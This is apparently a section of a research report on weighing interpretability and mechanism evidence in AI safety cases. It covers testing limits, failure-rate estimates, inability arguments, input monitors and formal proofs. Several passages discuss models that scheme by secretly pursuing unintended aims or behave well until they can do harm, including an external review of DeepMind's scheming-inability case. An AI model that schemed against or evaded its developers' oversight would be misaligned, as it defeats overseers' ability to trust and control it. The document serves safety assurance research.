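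In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that failures are independent, using ordinary software. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random inputs. On average, a program failed on about 0.07 percent of the inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if failures were independent.

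Susan Brilliant, John Knight and Nancy Leveson later found that programmers had sometimes made unrelated mistakes that still caused failures on the same inputs. Some inputs were hard to handle, and having the programmers work separately didn't make them easier.

Neural networks show the same problem. Wu tested ELF and Leela Zero, which other teams had trained independently, and both misjudged rings of stones as KataGo did. Rocha and colleagues trained ensembles of networks on a wave whose pattern changes with distance from the center. An exact rule recovered from the same training data determined the answers to 56.3 percent of the test questions far from that data, but the ensembles were confidently wrong on those questions.

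The heuristics inside a single network have even more in common than these separate systems, since they come from the same training run and the same data. If the training data rarely includes rings of stones, none of the heuristics will have been trained much on them. The random slips that Meyerson and colleagues removed by voting are different, because repeated answers to the same question often vary. Overlap between heuristics helps with random slips and can make up for one missing or weak heuristic, but it can't be relied on where the training data has a gap.

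Researchers could measure this directly by replacing each heuristic in a network with a formula and working out which answers it supports on unusual inputs. They could then compare how often the heuristics are wrong at the same time with how often that would happen if their errors were independent. They would have to include leftover heuristics, such as the first-symbol rule in the parentheses networks, even though these make no difference on ordinary inputs.

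### Where to look for each kind of failure

The row on slips applies to carry errors in long sums as well as to the Tower of Hanoi. The first two rows can both apply to one network, such as the taxi network, which usually failed after a single detour.

| Kind of implementation | Where it fails | How abruptly | How correlated the failures are | How to find them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristics with gaps between them | Inputs to which few rules apply | Often gradually, with shrinking margins | High among inputs that lack the same cues | Check low-margin answers and score each type of input separately |
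| Rules that are wrong about a rare structure | Structures that training seldom included, such as large rings in Go | Suddenly, sometimes with high confidence | High, even across separately trained networks | Train an adversary, or separate features that usually occur together |
| Algorithm with a limited number of steps | Inputs that need more steps than the network has learned to handle | Steeply, beyond a certain size | High, because most inputs beyond the limit fail | Increase the size, and vary the content at a fixed size |
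| Sound procedure with occasional slips | Long calculations | Gradually with each added step, but steeply for whole answers | Low if slips are random, higher if one mistake causes others | Measure errors per step and repeat the same question |
| Sound procedure with the wrong aim | Situations where the intended goal and its stand-in separate | Suddenly, with no loss of skill | High, because the same aim operates each time | Move the goal away from whatever accompanied it in training |

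## Weighing mechanism evidence in a safety case

People deciding whether to deploy an AI system rarely know for certain how it works inside. They may have thousands of correct test answers, a circuit study that explains part of the task, and reports of how similar networks have failed. A safety case combines such evidence into one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the standard definition of a safety case as a structured and well-supported argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain's nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965. Engineers are supposed to keep a safety case up to date until they retire the system.

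### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds a safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, such as "this model can't help criminals break into computer systems". Evidence can be a test result, a mathematical proof or an expert's opinion, and it has to bear directly on a specific claim. Arguments link the evidence to the claims.

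One common type of argument, called substitution, replaces a claim that is hard to check with a similar one that is easier to check. For example, a developer might argue that a model is bad at finding security flaws because it failed tasks that involve finding them. This argument needs a side-claim that the tasks and test conditions represent the real world. A defeater is a reason to think a claim could be false despite the evidence.

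Suppose a company wants a language model to add up invoices. It claims that the model will add correctly in use, and cites as evidence that the model got 3,000 test invoices right. This argument depends on a side-claim that the model will handle new invoices as well as it handled those. Testing more invoices from the same files adds evidence but doesn't support the side-claim. Evidence about the mechanism helps to assess it, because success on some invoices is a good reason to expect success on the rest if one procedure handles them all, but success on one kind is a poor guide to another if separate rules handle different kinds.

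### How far clean tests go

The 3/n rule gives an upper limit on a system's failure rate, with 95 percent confidence, after it passes n randomly drawn tests without a failure. A system that fails on a share p of inputs has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all n tests. This chance falls below 5 percent when p is more than about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.1 percent, and a single failure among them would raise it to about 0.16 percent.

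Besides needing test inputs drawn like those in use, the rule holds only as long as nobody changes the system.

Even when those conditions hold, testing can't show that a system is reliable enough for the most critical uses. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Engineers would have to run one copy for about 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies at once for 114 years, before they could expect to see a failure.

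Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could extrapolate from the fall in failure rate as they fix bugs. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

The problem is much smaller for systems that act rarely. By the same reasoning, a system that handles one input a month and that engineers can test ten times a second would need only 16 days of testing. Language models also run quickly, but someone has to check whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it.

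In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) give 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable chance that AI systems cause a catastrophe during a deployment. If a model answers a billion requests during the deployment, and any one of them could cause the catastrophe, the chance per request has to stay below about one in a trillion. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing would take three trillion tests without a failure.

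In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly concluded that combining tests with other evidence raises the reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not enough for the most critical software.

Other evidence can still greatly strengthen the conclusions we draw from testing. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that n hours without a failure give only about even odds of another n hours without one, if we know nothing else about the system. But someone who is already 95 percent confident that the software has no faults can draw a conclusion about ten times as strong from the same tests. With ordinary software, that confidence can come from knowing how engineers designed and checked the code. Evidence that a network runs a general algorithm might also provide some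 confidence, but less, because a network can run a general algorithm and still make occasional errors.

### Putting untested inputs into the estimate

We can make the role of mechanism evidence explicit with a small calculation. All the numbers in it are invented:

- The network fails on 0.1 percent of inputs like those in the tests.
- In use, 2 percent of inputs lie outside the tested range.
- On those inputs, the network fails 1 percent of the time if its mechanism is general and 30 percent of the time if it relies on heuristics.
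- The person deciding has a credence (a degree of belief, stated as a probability) of 80 percent that the mechanism is general.

The expected failure rate on outside inputs is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%. The overall rate is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 6.8%, or about 0.23%. More than half of the expected failures come from the untested 2% of inputs.

The company could lower the expected failure rate by studying the mechanism. If its credence that the mechanism is general rose to 95 percent, the rate would fall to 0.15 percent. The company could instead keep unusual inputs away from the network. If only 0.2 percent of inputs were outside the tested range, the rate would fall to 0.11 percent, even if the company learned nothing new about the mechanism. Without restricting inputs, even complete certainty that the mechanism is general would lower the rate only to 0.12 percent, because a general mechanism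 still fails on 1 percent of inputs outside the tested range.

### How fragile the numbers are

Nobody has a good way to measure most of these quantities. The failure rate under heuristics is especially hard to estimate, since it depends on which heuristics the network uses and which inputs it receives. The table varies one assumption at a time and shows the expected failure rate before and after each remedy.

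| Assumption | No remedy | Credence raised to 95% | Outside inputs cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.23% | 0.15% | 0.11% |
| Heuristics fail on 5% of outside inputs | 0.13% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| Heuristics fail on 90% of outside inputs | 0.47% | 0.21% | 0.14% |
| 10% of inputs are outside the tested range | 0.77% | 0.34% | 0.17% |
| The general mechanism fails on 50% of outside inputs | 1.02% | 1.08% | 0.19% |

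The totals vary by a factor of almost eight before any remedy, so presenting 0.23 percent in a safety case as a measured value would be a mistake. The comparison between the remedies is more reliable. Raising credence from 80 to 95 percent removes at most three quarters of the risk from heuristics, while cutting outside inputs to a tenth removes nine tenths of all the risk from outside inputs. In this model, cutting outside inputs therefore always reduces risk more, provided that the remaining outside inputs are no riskier than the ones removed.

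In the last row, more confidence that the mechanism is general makes the estimate worse. This can happen when a network runs a real algorithm but can carry out only a limited number of steps, like the shuffle-tracking networks that failed on sequences longer than those they had trained on. A claim that the mechanism is general is reassuring only if the domain it covers includes the inputs the company is worried about.

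An average failure rate can also hide the risk of exceeding a limit. In the original example, the failure rate is 0.12 percent if the mechanism is general and 0.70 percent if it isn't. A company that can tolerate at most 0.5 percent might accept the average of 0.23 percent, but it would have a one-in-five chance of exceeding its limit. The failures would probably be clustered, since inputs that lack the same cues tend to cause the same heuristics to fail, so one customer with an unusual invoice format could see nearly all of them.

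Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical risk limits in their template because nobody can yet evaluate such limits reliably for frontier AI, and they worry that numbers would suggest more rigor than exists. That is a good reason not to publish an overall risk figure, but a rough calculation can still show which assumptions matter. Strigini (2025), in *A brief update on inevitable doubt*, argues that writing a reliability claim as a formal probability argument shows which evidence is missing and usually makes the claim more modest. Strigini recalls that Bev Littlewood asked in the 1980s how a requirement of one catastrophic failure per billion flights had turned into a claim that an Airbus control system met it.

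### How strong an inspection has to be

Raising the credence that a network runs a general algorithm from 80 to 95 percent moves the odds from 4 to 1 to 19 to 1. By Bayes' theorem, this requires an inspection result that is nearly five times as likely if the network runs a general algorithm as if it uses heuristics.

Few interpretability studies let us calculate this ratio, because that requires many networks for which the right answer is known. The study of 79 networks that turned statements into questions is an exception. Of the 53 networks that mostly followed the right rule on new sentences, 45 (85 percent) had the telltale attention head, as did 14 of the other 26 (54 percent). The head was therefore only about 1.6 times as likely to appear in a network that mostly followed the right rule as in one that did not. Evidence of that strength would raise a credence of 80 percent to 86 percent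 and lower the expected failure rate from 0.23 to 0.20 percent.

Clymer and colleagues suggest a way to measure how well an inspection method works. An evaluator trains two models that behave alike on ordinary inputs, but one misbehaves on a narrow set of other inputs. Developers must then tell the models apart from their internals, using only inputs on which the two behave the same. The same exercise would work for telling general algorithms from heuristics. If a team correctly labels 90 percent of the networks with general algorithms but also calls 30 percent of the heuristic networks general, its verdict of "general" has a likelihood ratio of 3 (90/30). Clymer and colleagues caution that such exercises depend on an analogy between the practice models and the real one, which may not hold.

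Testing the network directly on inputs from outside the tested range can give much stronger evidence, if the company can get some. A network that fails on 30 percent of these inputs has a 2.8 percent chance of passing ten in a row, while one that fails on 1 percent has a 90 percent chance. Ten clean tests are about 32 times as likely under the general mechanism, so they would raise the credence from 80 to over 99 percent. These calculations assume that the ten inputs are drawn at random from everything outside the tested range. Testers actually collect the unusual inputs that come to mind, and the dangerous ones may be those that nobody thought of. Inspection helps most with those inputs, especially when it suggests a specific one to try, as when researchers predicted that "@@" would disrupt Claude's line breaks.

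### Why the direction of the claim matters

Safety cases for frontier AI often claim that a model can't do something dangerous, whereas the claims so far have been that a system will do something reliably. Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument. The developer thinks of ways the model could cause a catastrophe, designs simpler proxy tasks that the model would have to manage first, and shows that it fails them even after being trained on them.

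Evidence of a general mechanism weakens a claim that a model is unable to do something dangerous. A model that uses a general procedure to find flaws in short programs may be able to find them in programs longer than those it was tested on. Its success on short programs is less worrying if it only recognizes a few familiar kinds of flaw.

The cause of a failure matters as well. A model that gets each step of a dangerous 50-step task right 90 percent of the time (these numbers are invented too) would complete the whole task about once in 200 attempts, so 20 attempts would probably show no success. If the errors are random slips in a sound procedure, someone could run each step five times and take the majority answer. Each step would then be right about 99 percent of the time, and the whole task would succeed about 65 percent of the time. A small model used this kind of repeated voting to solve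 a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with more than a million moves. If the model fails because it has no working rule for one of the steps, voting won't help.

| Finding about the mechanism | "It will do this reliably" | "It can't do this dangerous thing" |
|---|---|---|
| General procedure with rare slips | Stronger | Weaker, because the skill may extend beyond the tests |
| General procedure with frequent slips | Weaker for single answers | Weaker, because voting or checking could remove the slips |
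| Heuristics with gaps | Weaker | Somewhat stronger, if the dangerous tasks fall in the gaps |
| A limit on the number of steps | Unaffected for inputs within the limit | Stronger only if the model can't get around the limit by writing out its steps |

A network can also have a general mechanism and still score poorly on a test, as the network that learned addition modulo 113 did partway through training. This is one reason Clymer and colleagues want developers to train a model on the proxy tasks before claiming that it can't do them.

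Evidence that a model uses heuristics doesn't straightforwardly support an inability claim either. Goemans and colleagues propose testing the easiest ways to cause harm with cyberattacks, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This assumes that tasks easier for people are also easier for the model. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved a puzzle that takes 31 moves and failed one that takes only 11. A model that relies on rules learned from particular kinds of text might fail at a simple attack yet manage a more sophisticated one that is better documented.

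In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) expect early safety cases to rely on inability arguments, but point out that these stop working once models become capable of causing serious harm. Developers will then have to argue that their safeguards are sufficient or that the model reliably behaves well, and there are no established methods for supporting either argument. Finding a general mechanism would weaken an inability argument, but it would support the claim that the model reliably behaves well, as long as the mechanism has the right aim.

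### What templates and developers use

Clymer and colleagues rated 16 kinds of safety argument in March 2024. Four of them could draw on how a model computes its answers or show how it will generalize:

| Argument | Practical now or soon | Greatest confidence it could give | Usable for very powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Weak to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Patterns in how similar models generalize | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |
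| The model's written reasoning | Strong | Strong | Weak to moderate |
| Formal proof about the model | Weak | Strong | Strong |

Clymer and colleagues were mainly concerned with models that behave well only until they see a chance to do harm, so their ratings don't apply exactly to the question of algorithms and heuristics. Their main doubt about interpretability, that an inspection may not be fine-grained enough, still applies, so a researcher who finds no sign of a certain kind of reasoning can't conclude that it's absent. Their low rating for the practicality of formal proofs also still seems right for networks, since compact proofs have so far covered only tiny ones.

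The template by Goemans and colleagues relies on behavioral evidence. What it lists as "internal" evidence is documents from inside the company, such as development logs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is more hopeful about mechanistic interpretability, which it says could help build safety cases and check that a model has really unlearned a dangerous skill. It also lists, as a current research frontier, techniques that outperform methods without access to a model's internals, which implies that researchers can't yet count on them to do so.

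In a detailed safety case, Google DeepMind argues that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. The company reasons that the model would need both exceptional stealth and an awareness of its own situation to do so, and that tests show it lacks at least one of these.

Six people led by Stephen Barrett spent about four person-months examining this case for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They judged that the results moderately support the claim that the model lacks these abilities on DeepMind's test tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks them in deployment. The support weakens at the substitution step, from tested tasks to real ones. The reviewers also point out that the tests observe behavior, whereas the safety claim is about internal abilities. They think behavioral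 tests alone can't justify a high-stakes deployment of a system whose workings are unknown.

They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make its deployment decision or had written it only as research, so the safety case is limited evidence about how the company decides. They did find an assumption in the company's model card, a short public document about a model: if a model stays below a certain warning level in tests, models DeepMind develops before the next scheduled tests won't reach the dangerous level either. The gap between the two levels works as a safety margin if abilities grow gradually, but relying on it is riskier if a new model can acquire a general mechanism where the previous one had heuristics.

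The reviewers applied a method from the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, which sets the required rigor based on how severe a failure would be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether anyone could control it. By that method, the possible harms from using a frontier model throughout a company like Google called for a high level of rigor. The reviewers add that, besides tests, aviation, nuclear power and medical devices require evidence about how an organization develops a product and manages safety. For neural networks, such evidence can't replace inspecting the trained network, because two training runs with the same design and data can produce different mechanisms.

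Outsiders often have much less evidence. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagine a robot manufacturer that wants an AI agent to write code for machines that work alongside people. A safety case for the underlying model would help the manufacturer, which could add its own arguments about its factory and its checks. As of August 2026, frontier developers did not provide such safety cases.

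Barrett and colleagues also warn that a safety case or a system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) no longer proves that anyone understands the system, because people write these documents under time pressure and increasingly with AI's help. The researchers propose that the decision-maker should have to explain the safety argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. The decision-maker should also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. The researchers have designed tests for this but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

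### Whether to rely on interpretability at all

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can understand machine-learning systems well enough for their internal workings to support a critical safety claim. Butler and Finelli's argument about ordinary software gives a more general reason for doubt. Engineers hoped to avoid impossible amounts of testing by modeling a system's internal structure, for example as several separately written programs that vote. This approach depended on the programs failing independently, which nobody could establish without another impossible amount of testing. When researchers checked, the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Similarly, explaining a neural network can replace the claim that it will handle untested inputs with the claim that the explanation holds on those inputs, which still has to be established.

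The tools also have weaknesses. Lee and colleagues discuss sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to break a model's activations into features that people can interpret. Changing one feature often affects several behaviors, or has different effects on similar inputs. In one case, researchers studied a model's activations on chat conversations and found a feature linked to refusing requests. The feature no longer worked the same way when they gave the model ordinary web text. A safety argument that relied on this feature to extend its conclusions from tested to untested inputs would have failed at that step.

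Barez and colleagues list further risks. An interpretability method can stop working in deployment, an attacker can exploit what it reveals, and the research takes time and money away from other safety work. They regard interpretability as one method among many.

The best argument for including mechanism evidence is that nothing else fully replaces it. Tests can't cover inputs that nobody thought of, and a developer who ignores the mechanism is still assuming something about it. Lee and colleagues accept most of the criticism of current methods but argue that interpretability could serve as a form of evaluation if its claims can be falsified by experiment, can be reproduced by other researchers, and predict behavior that nobody has yet observed. Many published claims don't meet these conditions.

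Using interpretability to challenge a safety case is also easier to defend than using it to support one. An explanation has to be complete to show that a network will handle every input, but a researcher can show that it won't by finding one suspicious rule and one input on which the rule goes wrong. Running the network on that input will show whether it fails, and if the suspicion is mistaken, the company has only wasted a test. A sensible policy is therefore to act fairly readily on internal evidence of a heuristic, but to require successful predictions before relying on internal evidence of an algorithm.

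An explanation used to support a safety case doesn't have to be exact. Barrett and colleagues borrow the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea that a simplification can be acceptable if it is true enough for the decision at hand. "This network adds by placing numbers on circles" is true of both the Clock and the Pizza. That may be enough to tell someone whether the network has merely memorized its training sums, but it doesn't tell them which pairs of numbers the network will get wrong, because that differs between the two methods.

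### Keeping unfamiliar inputs away from the network

In the invented example, reducing the share of outside inputs did more than learning about the mechanism. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this general approach, combining narrow operating domains, runtime checks, and simpler components that guard against the system's mistakes. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that engineers should aim for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI".

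The simplest measure is to restrict the domain. If a company lets a network add only pairs of numbers with up to three digits, it can test all one million pairs. Then it no longer matters for safety whether the network uses an algorithm, heuristics or a table. However, the restricted system does less. People also tend to extend a useful system to new tasks, so the software itself has to enforce the limit.

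When a company can't define the domain so neatly, it can use a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs and sends them to a person. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 inputs are outside the tested range, and the monitor catches 90 percent of them. That leaves 20 undetected, which is close to the tenfold reduction in the example. But if the monitor also flags 5 percent of the 9,800 ordinary inputs, it produces 490 false alarms, compared with 180 correct ones. Nearly three in four alarms would be false, and the people who check them may stop looking carefully.

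A monitor can also miss inputs that are unfamiliar in ways it doesn't check for. The string `())(` could easily pass as ordinary because it contains the same two symbols as the training strings, in equal numbers. In Go, a ring of stones didn't register as unusual in KataGo's evaluations either, which typically gave it a high chance of winning for most of each game it lost that way. Knowing which heuristics a network uses would help someone design a better monitor, so these measures reduce the need for mechanism evidence but don't remove it.

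Clymer and colleagues describe another way to avoid sudden jumps into unfamiliar conditions by expanding a system's use in stages and monitoring the error rate at each one. This works well for failures that gradually become more common, but it gives little warning of failures that appear all at once, such as when an algorithm runs out of steps.

A guard can check answers instead of inputs. For example, ordinary software can recompute an invoice total and reject the network's answer if it is wrong, however the network arrived at it. But if the software can recompute every answer, it could replace the network for that task.

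### Having the model write code and prove it correct

A company can have a model write a program for a task once instead of asking the model to do the task each time. People can read the program, test it and, in some cases, prove that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what it should do. If they prove this, the company can rely on the proof for every input in the specified domain, so the mechanism the model used to write the program no longer matters.

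A proof checker lets people rely on a model's proofs however the model finds them, because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model invents nonsense along the way, since the checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately. A model that relies on heuristics and finds a valid proof once in a hundred attempts is therefore slower than one that always succeeds, but just as trustworthy for this purpose.

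Such proofs have usually taken so much expert work that they were impractical for most projects. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes one of the first large successes, CompCert, a verified compiler from 2005. (A compiler translates a program into processor instructions.) Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would make verification cheap enough to become common. AI also increases the need for verification, because people would otherwise have to review all the code that models write. If a model could prove its code correct, he would prefer that code to handwritten code, which has bugs.

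Such guarantees can be narrow, though. A proof that a program never crashes with a memory error doesn't establish that the program gives the right answers. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which people can easily get wrong. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Clymer and colleagues expect the weakest point of any formal argument to be whether its assumptions hold in the real world.

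If the model still decides when to run the verified program, it may pass the program the wrong numbers, or make the same mistakes as models that did long sums in code. The invoice company can avoid this by having ordinary software send every total to the program. It may still need the model to read the amounts from scanned invoices, and for that step it would have to rely again on testing, monitoring and whatever it can learn about the model's mechanism.

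Many of the tasks people want AI to do have no precise specification. For example, nobody can define a correct diagnosis in terms that a proof checker could apply to a patient's records. A doctor who gets a surprising diagnosis from a model for a puzzling patient can't ask for a proof, and still has to judge whether the model's record on other patients applies to this one.
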